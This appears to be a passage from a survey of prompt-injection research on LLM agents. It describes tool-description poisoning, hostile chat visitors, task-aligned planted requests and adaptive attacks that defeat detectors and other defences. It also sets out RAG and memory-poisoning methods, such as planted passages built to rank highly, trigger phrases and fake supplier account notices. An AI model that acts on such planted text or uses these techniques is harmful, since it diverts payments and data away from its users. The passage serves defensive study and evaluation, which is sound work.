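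Other tests count less harmful outcomes as successful attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier test in which an attack succeeded if the model printed a chosen phrase. Success shows that the attacker can steer the model's output, but a model that prints a harmless phrase on command might still refuse to send money.

An attack can also do harm without any unauthorized call. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, let a seller write the text attached to its own product, which a personal assistant running on GPT-5 read. The text told the assistant in general terms to favour the product, connect it to whatever the user needed, and offer help with the next steps. It gave the assistant no new permissions, changed no facts about the product and contained nothing about the user. But the assistant already had access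 to the user's preferences, so it could supply personal reasons that the seller didn't know.

Wang and colleagues counted a success only when a simulated user approved the seller's product. Compared with neutral text, approvals rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Other language models played the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real buyers would agree. A monitor that watched only for forbidden tool calls would have found nothing wrong. Qu and colleagues call this kind of failure a loss of judgment integrity.

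### Visitors to a public support agent

In most of these tests, the user is honest and the attack is in a document. A company that puts a support agent on its website also has to deal with hostile users, because anyone can message the agent without logging in. The agent looks up orders and issues refunds with the company's credentials. A hostile visitor is a content attacker who also writes the user's messages.

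He and colleagues point out that an agent facing a hostile user can just refuse, while an agent that finds planted text in a document must ignore that text and still finish the honest user's job. The support agent has an easier task in this respect because it can turn away a suspicious visitor without failing anyone else.

Several common defences stop working when the attacker is a visitor typing into the chat. Training a model to rank the user's words above text from tools gives the attacker's words the higher rank. Marking tool results as untrusted doesn't affect a message typed into the chat, and repeating the user's request after each tool result repeats the attack. The visitor also sees every reply and can try again at once, while someone who planted an email may never learn what the agent did with it. The better protection is to give the agent only the authority that the visitor has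 proved they have, and to enforce that limit with software outside the model. For example, an anonymous visitor could ask about opening hours but would have to log in before the agent could read an order.

AgentDojo's success rates don't cover this case, because its user is always honest. Mellafe Zuvic's experiment with a replica of a payment agent on WhatsApp is closer. Two cheaper models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials when the request resembled a routine finance update. Ten trials are too few to establish a rate of 100%, because a model that complied 80% of the time would still comply in all ten about once in nine such experiments.

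### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

The model reads the descriptions of its tools before its first tool call, and in AgentDojo they run to as many as 4,000 tokens. A description explains what a tool does, when to use it and what each argument means, so following it helps the model use the tool correctly. An outside supplier who writes a description, as often happens with tools connected through MCP, can add instructions about other tools.

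Suppose the company connects its payment agent to a stranger's currency converter. The converter works, but in its description the stranger also claims that the agent must send supplier records to the converter for validation before changing any payout account. Even if the employee never asks for a conversion, the model reads the description, so it may send the records to the stranger when she asks it to update a supplier's details. The stranger could instead use the description to instruct the model how to fill in the arguments of `update_payout_account`, and the attack might then succeed without the agent ever calling the converter.

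Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The supplier is also a content attacker, but unlike someone who sends an email, he doesn't need to wait for a search or a reply, because his text loads in every session that includes the tool. A detector that scans only tool results never examines the tool's description. Even a planner like CaMeL's, which chooses its tool calls before it reads untrusted data, uses the tools' descriptions to make its plan, so a poisoned description can influence that plan.

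A developer can reduce the risk by reading the whole description before connecting a tool, keeping a copy, and blocking the tool if the text later changes. If the developer approves only the tool's name, the supplier can still rewrite the description. AgentDojo puts its planted text in the data that tools return, so a low score on it is weak evidence about how a model would treat a poisoned description.

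### Cheaper models and flagships

Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 paper summarizes tests of 27 models in which cheaper models attempted unauthorized calls about 3.2 times as often as flagships. The mean attempt rate was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagships. Two of the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, attempted the call in every trial, and gemini-3.1-flash-lite did so in 98% of trials. Among the flagships, glm-5.2 attempted it in 8.7% of trials and gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did. But some flagships also had high rates, so a company can't infer from a model's price that it is safe.

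This matters because companies have an incentive to use cheap models for high-volume work such as reading support tickets. Mellafe Zuvic calls the cheaper group "deployment-tier" for that reason, but he inferred the label from the models' cost and suitability and didn't observe which models companies run.

The pattern appears to reverse the one in AgentDojo's first results, where more capable models were easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that the weaker models of 2024 often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the planted text. A cheap model in 2026 can easily make a single tool call, so lack of ability no longer protects it, and developers may have worked harder to make their flagship models resist planted instructions. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it, and the two used different tasks and scoring rules.

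The means are also rough. Each counts every model equally, however widely it is used, and the source reports no paired confidence interval for the difference between the groups. The sweep comes from the author's own companion benchmark, so other groups would need to reproduce the result with their own tasks. We can conclude that the cheaper models in this sweep were more exposed on average, but not that cheaper models in general are 3.2 times as exposed.

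### Requests that look like part of the job

Mellafe Zuvic also reports paired tests in which the attacker asks for the same dangerous action in two ways. The crude version only asks for the action, while the task-aligned version presents it as a step the agent must take to finish the user's job. The table shows the share of trials in which each model attempted the action.

| Model | Crude request | Task-aligned request | Change |
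|---|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 | +0.717 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0.000 | 0.571 | +0.571 |
| mistral-large | 0.027 | 0.459 | +0.432 |
| Latam-GPT, English | 0.320 | 0.520 | +0.200 |
| Latam-GPT, Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 | −0.200 |

The first three models had 46 to 74 paired trials each, and their confidence intervals are far from zero. A developer who tested gemma-3-12b-it only with crude requests would have seen no failures and might have concluded the model was safe.

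A model has learned to finish the job its user gave it. A crude planted request conflicts with that job, and a model can detect the conflict. When the request is presented as a required step, following it looks like part of the job. The supplier's message about a new bank account works this way, because the employee asked the agent to deal with the mail, and suppliers sometimes change banks. Agents have to follow many legitimate requests of this kind, so a developer can't train a model to reject them all without making it useless.

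Latam-GPT, a model built for Latin America, attempted the action more often in English when the request was task-aligned, but the increase was small enough to be chance once the analysis adjusted for capability. In Spanish, it attempted the action less often when the request was task-aligned. Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed version of the model that had to write its tool calls as plain text, so formatting errors may explain part of the drop. The paired tests also use only one author's corpus, one way of delivering the planted text, and single-turn conversations. A longer conversation would give the model more chances to notice something odd and the attacker more chances to build a convincing story.

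### Figures in the developers' system cards

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which gives an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

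According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed this benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, using tools and operating a computer screen, and draws on 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The outside partners make the comparison more credible, but Anthropic published its competitors' scores on a test it helped design and might have used to guide its own training.

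Results for the same model can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Part of the reason may be that a coding agent works mostly with structured files, while an agent that operates a screen sees whatever a web page displays.

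Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that scan incoming text, can matter more than the model. In VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.8 card, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against a coding agent, and safeguards cut this to 2.09%. Professional testers also tested browser agents in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The attack success rate was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A developer who uses the same model through a different product may not get the same safeguards, so the lower rates might not apply to their agent.

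The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents across 129 scenarios. This is a large improvement, but zero successes in 129 independent trials would also be consistent with a true rate of about 2.3%, and the result applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. The article notes that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5.

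OpenAI's and Google's models are harder to compare on these terms. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Such a test shows whether OpenAI has fixed old problems but gives little idea of how the model would handle a determined attacker with new methods. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the comparison comes from the Gray Swan results published with Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92% for competing models in those results.

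### What a hundred attempts can do

A content attacker can usually send more than one message, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a defence misses each message with probability p = 1%, independently of the others, an attacker who sends k = 100 messages has a 1 − 0.99^100 chance, or about 63%, of getting at least one through.

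PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* cites a rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk. How large the risk is depends on what the 1% measures. If it is the rate for each message, the formula gives 63% after a hundred messages. If it is the rate after a hundred messages, the rate for each message is about 0.01%.

The system cards give rates for both one attempt and many, so we can compare the formula with measurements.

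| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured rate | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

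The 63% measured for Opus 4.5 matches the worked example only by coincidence, since their single-attempt rates differ. The measured rate is lower than the formula predicts in every row, and the gap is widest after many attempts.

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of falling for each message in half of its tasks and no chance in the other half. The average chance per message is 1%, as before. After a hundred messages, the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable tasks and none of the others, or 43% of all tasks instead of 63%. If a model always gives the same response to identical text, resending that text doesn't improve the attacker's chances at all.

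If the attacker learns from each refusal, the formula, which assumes independent attempts, underestimates the danger. Someone who emails a false account number may hear nothing back, but he can test different versions on his own copy of a similar agent and send only the one that worked. Defenders can lower k without improving the model, for instance by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages.

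### Ranking, marking and detecting

Developers try to make the model itself resist planted text, or they put a filter in front of the model. One approach, instruction-hierarchy training, teaches the model to obey the developer first and the user second, and to give text from tools the least authority. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights anyone can download, this way. He et al. found that ready-made attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark still succeeded against it 47.3% of the time on average. An automated search that revised its attacks succeeded on 92.5% of 40 difficult tasks. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to follow a hierarchy will do so, although a result from one fairly small model doesn't show that the same training fails in a flagship model.

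Another approach changes how text is presented to the model without changing the model itself. Spotlighting puts special markers around tool results and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the planted text no longer comes last. Nasr and colleagues tested both defences on AgentDojo. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the rates rose above 95% with attacks that adapted to the defence.

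Spotlighting depends on the model recognizing genuine markers, and an attacker can write fake ones. In tests by He and colleagues, a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a chat succeeded against the small model Qwen3-4B in 46.2% of cases with no defence and 45.7% with spotlighting. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, reduced the rate to 17.4%. But Nasr and colleagues found that planted text could still get past sandwiching by claiming to be a necessary step towards fulfilling that request.

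Detectors are separate programs, usually small language models, that read incoming text and block whatever resembles an attack. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful messages read like routine office procedures, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

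A detector that catches an attack may still prevent the agent from completing the user's task. The detectors that He and colleagues tested discard the entire tool result, including the information the agent needed, when they find something suspicious. On Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 10.3%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 44.5% to 25.5%. If an agent handles supplier mail, an outsider could exploit this by adding suspicious text to a message so that the detector discards it.

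A more elaborate detector, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the document, and MELON blocks it. An automated attack that used no knowledge of MELON's design succeeded 76% of the time. With that knowledge, the attacker found text that affected the agent differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

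### Attackers who know the defence

These adaptive results come from a study of 12 defences by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the promising ones to improve the next batch. The researchers chose the method most likely to work against each defence. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, though the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Some of the 12 were defences against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, so the study isn't solely about planted text.

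They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A company facing one attacker is in a better position than one facing 500, but a popular product may well attract that many.

The study's conditions favour the attacker, with no tight limit on computing power and, for detectors, access to the confidence score after each attempt. Someone emailing a payment agent would not see that score. Nasr and colleagues defend these conditions on the usual security principle that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker lacking knowledge or resources. An attacker can download an open detector and practise on it, so the assumption is plausible for that kind of defence. The figures are still closer to a worst case than to a forecast, and Nasr and colleagues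 warn against using them to rank the defences, because the tests differed between defences. They also accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Another defence is to attack the model during development, collect the attacks that work, and train the model to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology reported an experiment in which training on a larger collection of attacks often didn't make the model more resistant.

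In one experiment, researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. RL-Hammer broke 33.4% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful attacks, while PISmith broke 68.8% and collected 7,132. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks had a worst-case success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

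Those percentages are 19 and 11 of 40 tasks. The researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. With so small a sample, a gap of eight or more tasks would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model copies recordings of good behaviour. The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four combinations of model and training method, but two of those three gaps were only one task and two tasks. In the fourth combination, the larger collection did better by one task. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger model, but weak evidence that it tends to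 produce a weaker one.

The proposed explanation is that the attack tools keep using the same tricks. Once a tool finds one that works, such as claiming that the user's job is already done, it earns more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, and RL-Hammer's designers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of versions of one trick might teach the model to resist only that trick. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) says that when a vendor claims to have tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, customers can fairly ask how many were really different.

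To test this explanation, the researchers used language models to sort the attacks by strategy and estimate how well each collection covered the strategies in a set of unseen attacks. Coverage stopped improving early for both tools. They then built a third tool, which earns extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new strategy. It collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the others, and the Qwen3-4B copy trained on them by reinforcement learning had a worst case of 20%. This fits the view that variety matters more than number, but variety may not be the whole explanation. The collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled tasks, and nobody has checked the automated coverage scores against human judgments.

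Training also made some agents worse at ordinary tasks. Before training, Llama-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present. After it learned from recordings based on RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed only 15.5%, which makes its low worst-case attack rate of 15% less impressive. The full PIPETTE system is meant to avoid this by having the agent check, before each action, whether a tool result contains instructions and whether the planned call serves the user's request. It also uses feedback on individual words of the agent's reasoning, so that the model can learn where it went wrong. With this training, Llama-8B completed 41.2% of the ordinary tasks.

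PIPETTE's results under attack are much better than those of the earlier defences. Attack searches that made about 250 attempts per task succeeded on no more than 10% of the 40 hard tasks for any of the three models tested this way. But a small language model wrote the attacks, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. The same search succeeded on only 12.5% of the tasks against Llama-8B with Meta-SecAlign, another trained defence, while Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% against Meta-SecAlign in their own tests. The search succeeded on only 17.5% of the tasks against the undefended Llama-8B, which suggests that it was weak against that model with or without a defence. The attack success rate against MELON rose by 19 points when the attacker learned how MELON worked, and PIPETTE has not yet been tested against a strong attacker who knows how it works.

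## Experiments with poisoned documents and stored memory

An agent in AgentDojo will probably read the planted text. But an agent that answers from a large document index reads only a few passages for each question, so an outsider who adds a document to the index also needs the search to return it. An agent with stored memory may save something from a document today and act on it weeks later, when the document is no longer in its context.

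### How retrieval picks a passage

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits each document into passages, often of about 100 words, and an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder is a neural network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's, for example by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It then copies the k highest-scoring passages into the model's context, and the model writes its answer from them.

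The score reflects how closely a passage matches the question, not who wrote it or whether it is true. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted passage has to meet. It must score high enough to enter the top k, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. A passage that only repeats the question meets the first condition but gives the model no answer to copy. A convincing lie may meet the second and still rank too low for the model to read it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts:

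P = S ⊕ I

The symbol ⊕ means joining one text to another. S matches the question, and I contains the false claim. In the simplest version, S is the question itself, since that is the closest possible match.

Suppose the payment agent looks up a supplier's account in the company's index with k = 3. The index includes incoming mail, so an outsider has managed to add a false notice of a new account. The similarity scores here are invented.

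| Passage | Score | Rank before the attack | Rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False notice giving `acct_ATTACKER_999` | 0.91 | not in the index | 1 |
| Supplier record giving `acct_MERCHANT_001` | 0.86 | 1 | 2 |
| Last month's invoice | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule that staff must confirm new accounts by phone | 0.74 | 3 | 4 |

The notice pushes the phone rule out of the top three, so the model never reads the rule, although the attacker didn't change it or know about it. The genuine record is still in the context, and the model has to choose between two account numbers. Three planted passages that all scored above 0.86 would have filled the whole context, leaving no genuine record to contradict them.

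### Five false passages among millions

Zou and colleagues tested this attack on three public sets of trivia questions, with collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They took 100 questions from each set, chose a wrong answer for each, and planted five passages to support it. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query the model, and in the harder version didn't know anything about the retriever either. An attack counted as a success if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. In the harder version, attacks on Google's PaLM 2 succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets, and attacks on GPT-4 for 97%, 93% and 92%. With a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were between 94% and 100%.

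Five passages in 2.7 million is about 0.0002% of the collection, but that share matters little because a planted passage competes only with the few genuine passages on the same subject. It matters much more that the attacker planted as many passages as the model read for each question. In the smallest collection, 96% of what the model read for a target question came from the attacker. The 97% success rate therefore mostly shows that a model gives the answer in its documents when nearly all of them agree. When Zou and colleagues let the model read more than five passages, some had to be genuine, and the success rate fell.

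The attacker also has to know the question in advance, but not its exact wording. When the researchers reworded the questions, the attack still worked 87% of the time in the smallest collection. An outsider can easily guess that a payment agent will look up a supplier's account. The attack succeeded less often against an agent that chose its own searches, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52%. Such an agent's search terms may resemble the planted question less closely, and the agent can search again if the first results look odd.

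### A trigger in the user's request

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack on agents that retrieve examples to guide their next action. Each example pairs an earlier request with the solution the agent used. The attacker adds examples in which the request contains a short trigger phrase and the solution is harmful, such as making a driving agent stop suddenly or a medical-records agent delete patient data.

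The attack depends mainly on its trigger, a set of words found by an automated search. These words move any request containing them into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, where the poisoned examples also lie, so the retriever returns those examples. Other requests still match genuine examples, so the agent behaves normally and its owner sees little reason to investigate. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

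This attack assumes much more access than PoisonedRAG does. The attacker must add entries to the agent's own store, have a copy of the encoder, and get the trigger into the user's request. The copy of the encoder is the easiest requirement to relax, since triggers tuned on one encoder often worked on others, including an OpenAI encoder that outsiders can reach only through its public interface. The trigger is the main obstacle for an attacker who can only write what the agent reads, because an honest employee writes her own requests. The attacker would have to be the user himself or persuade the employee to paste in his text.

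The abstract reports an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. The poisoned entries were 20 of about 23,000 for the driving agent, 4 of 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and 2 of 700 for the medical-records agent. The last of these is about 0.29%, which is above the abstract's figure. The abstract's success rate matches the share of trials in which every retrieved example was poisoned, which was 81.2%. The attack had its intended effect on the agent's environment in only 62.6% of trials.

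Even the 62.6% figure may overstate the attack's effect. In one setting with Llama 3, the agent retrieved a rival attack's examples in only 1.2% of trials and never took the target action when it did, yet that attack scored 45.1% on the same end-to-end measure. The measure probably counts some mistakes the agent would have made without any attack.

### One passage against newer models

Later researchers gave the attacker fewer advantages. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, which needs only one poisoned document, even for questions that require several linked facts. In *DenialRAG* (2026), Zhurekbay, Liu and Li compared five single-passage attacks on eight models. Their attacker knew the question and its correct answer, could add one passage of at most 100 words, and had no access to the rest of the system. They used only questions that the system answered correctly before the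 attack. The table gives the range of success rates across three question sets for three of the models.

| What the planted passage does | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer (PoisonedRAG, one passage) | 40–65% | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| Supports it with invented authorities (AuthChain) | 63–82% | 57–72% | 29–47% |
| Names the correct answer and denies it (DenialRAG) | 84–87% | 62–77% | 31–44% |
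| Presents the wrong answer as a recent update (CorruptRAG) | 74–87% | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Instructs the model to give the wrong answer | 85–89% | 91–99% | 53–57% |

A single false statement misled GPT-5.5 less than half the time, whereas five passages misled most models over 90% of the time in 2024. Better models explain only part of this drop, since one passage misled even the small Mistral-7B just 61–73% of the time. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.2 followed planted instructions more often than GPT-4o mini did, and GPT-5.5 accepted false updates at about the same rate.

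More capable models can be easier to attack. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads false evidence across linked documents, so the model reaches the wrong conclusion only if it combines them. On one question set, the attack worked 88% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 46% on the much smaller Llama-2-7B, which often failed to combine the documents.

Success rates also depend on what the researchers count. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4. They succeeded in 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only one of its replies broke the study's safety rules, because the model tended to acknowledge the planted content without giving harmful instructions. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank models with similar results, though the gap between GPT-5.3 and Llama 4 is large.

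Most of these experiments skip the first step of RAG, in which software preprocesses documents, for example by splitting long ones into passages. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks work only when a document doesn't need preprocessing, as when it is short. Splitting a longer document may put the words that match the question in one passage and the false claim in another. This can protect a company against a false claim in a long report, but a supplier's email could easily be short enough to stay whole.

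### False records that contain no command

A false fact can redirect a payment even if it contains no instructions. Suppose a false notice reads like an ordinary supplier record, with a name, a date and the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`. An employee asks the agent to pay the supplier, the agent looks up the account, and the money goes to the attacker. A detector that searches for instructions would find none. A check that compares the agent's action with the request would also pass it, because the employee did ask the agent to pay that supplier.

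Zou and colleagues found that false facts worked better than planted instructions, with success rates of 97% versus 62%, 99% versus 93%, and 91% versus 71%. Part of the difference arose because the search ranked many of the instruction passages too low. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that the most effective attack varied by model, with instructions working best against GPT-5.2 and false updates working best against GPT-5.5.

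One common defence, a prompt that tells the model to be sceptical of what it retrieves, also worked less well against false facts than against planted instructions. With GPT-4o mini on one question set, the prompt cut the success rate of planted instructions from 86% to 25%, but that of false updates only from 79% to 41% and that of denials from 84% to 46%. This matters for the payment agent because the supplier's message about a new bank account is a false update.

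A model has often learned the answers to the trivia questions in training, and some defences rely on that. One of them, AstuteRAG, prompts the model to reconcile the passages with what it already knows. It held the success rates of all five attacks to 4–12% on GPT-5.2, but they still succeeded 31–77% of the time on GPT-5 mini. Payments differ because a model should not have learned a private supplier's account number in training, so it would have no answer of its own to compare with the passages.

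Another defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from separate groups of passages and takes a vote among the answers. It cut DenialRAG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 89% to 17% on one question set, but left rates as high as 44% in other tests. A vote helps only if genuine passages outnumber planted ones, and a company may have just one record of a supplier's account. These experiments all measured wrong answers, not how often an agent would send money to the wrong account.

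A low attack success rate can also make a defence look better than it is. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers usually count a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can bring the rate near zero by refusing most questions. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without the poison and the defence. Some defences caused the attacker's answer to appear where it hadn't before. The defences also ranked differently under different measures, such as whether the model endorsed the false answer or only mentioned it. A simple text match wrongly counts an attack as successful when the reply quotes a false account number in order to reject it.

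### How one reading becomes a stored rule

An agent normally starts each session with an empty context, so developers add a memory system to carry information forward. When a session ends, software, often using a language model, saves selected facts, preferences or a summary. Before a later session, it retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the context. In the 2023 test by Greshake and colleagues, the user had to ask the model to read its poisoned notes, whereas current memory systems retrieve entries automatically.

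Saving a claim to memory can also erase its origin. An email that says "the company prefers fast payments" might return a month later as a stored preference, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) splits the attack into writing, retrieval and use. The memory system must save the harmful meaning, return it for a later request, and add it to a context where it changes what the agent does. Writing alone does no damage, so a study that measures only that stage provides little evidence about harm.

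A proof of concept from the security company Forcepoint, described in ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, attacks a travel assistant through its stored memory. The attacker publishes a page that is designed to rank well in searches for emergency travel advice and contains text human visitors can't see. The assistant's browser tool downloads the page, and a separate program extracts all the text, visible and hidden, before the model reads it. The assistant saves the hidden text as a useful fact. When a user later asks for travel advice, the assistant retrieves the saved text and recommends the attacker's fake booking company. Forcepoint suggests that attackers could plant support contacts, vendors and approval rules in the same way. The demonstration comes from a vendor, and ITPro gives no success rate.

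Academic tests suggest that getting an agent to store an attacker's content is often the easy part of an attack. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants save false memories about their users. In the settings most favourable to the attacker, GPT-5.5 saved them in 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six kinds of memory poisoning on two agents. The attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average, and more often against agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively.

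Some earlier attacks worked only under unrealistic conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one of them required the agent to have stored the same text hundreds of times. A memory system could prevent this by discarding duplicates.

### Stored preferences that choose the tool

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly a rule saved in an agent's memory controls its later tool calls. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 36 tools from each of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Each tool had a safe version and a version labelled risky, and the agent's instructions were to prefer the safe one. The researchers saved a rule in the agent's memory to always use the risky version, cleared the conversation, and gave the agent an ordinary task. In control runs, where the memory was empty or held a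 harmless preference, the agent never chose the risky version.

With the harmful rule in memory, the agent chose the risky tool in 97–100% of trials. When another rule told it to use a faster payment procedure, it skipped or reordered safety steps in 53–69% of trials. In one demonstration, it sent $100 without first checking the risk or verifying the user. The agent still followed the tool preference in every trial after more than 30 rounds of unrelated work. Telling it in conversation to use safe tools helped only briefly, because the rule stayed in memory and the agent returned to it. An operator who finds a poisoned memory has to delete the entry.

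The high rates depend on a setup that favours the attack. In the published demonstrations, the user typed the rule and asked the agent to save it permanently, and the agent's instructions required it to follow stored preferences. Agents are supposed to obey their users' standing preferences, so these results show how strongly a stored rule affects an agent once it looks like the user's own, but not how often an outsider could create one through a web page or an email.

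Xu and colleagues varied some of these conditions. The attack still worked in at least 94% of trials when they removed the wording that gave stored preferences priority at retrieval, and in at least 92% when they put 100 harmless entries beside the harmful one. It worked just as well when the label openly described the risky tool as harmful.

### One poisoned tool result and five memory systems

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the position of a content attacker. They planted text in a single tool result during the agent's first task, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, with no further action by the attacker. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. In the table, the first four columns of figures are for plain planted text, and the fifth is for text that another model had improved over several rounds of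 testing.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Share of those in which the agent acted on it | All later tasks affected | Affected, improved text | Affected, after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
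| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

With A-MEM, 89.8% of later tasks retrieved the planted text, and the agent acted on it in 23.4% of those, or 21.0% of all later tasks. Nearly every run had stored the text, so a study that reported only how often the text was stored would have overstated the harm almost fivefold. Graphiti stored the text just as reliably, but it usually returned short facts about how things are related, and these often omitted the instruction.

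The last column is the most realistic, because an agent in use would normally have a history before it met an attacker. These runs began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory, which competed with the planted text for retrieval. They also mixed four kinds of work, which weakens the attack by itself, so the history doesn't explain the whole drop. With Memora, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but it reached at least one task in 45% of the runs. The second figure matters if one of those tasks is a payment that nobody can reverse.

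A test that covers only the first session can miss most of the damage. With the improved text and A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of first sessions but in 44% of later tasks. An employee who checks the agent's work on the day it reads a suspicious email might see nothing wrong and have no reason to check again.

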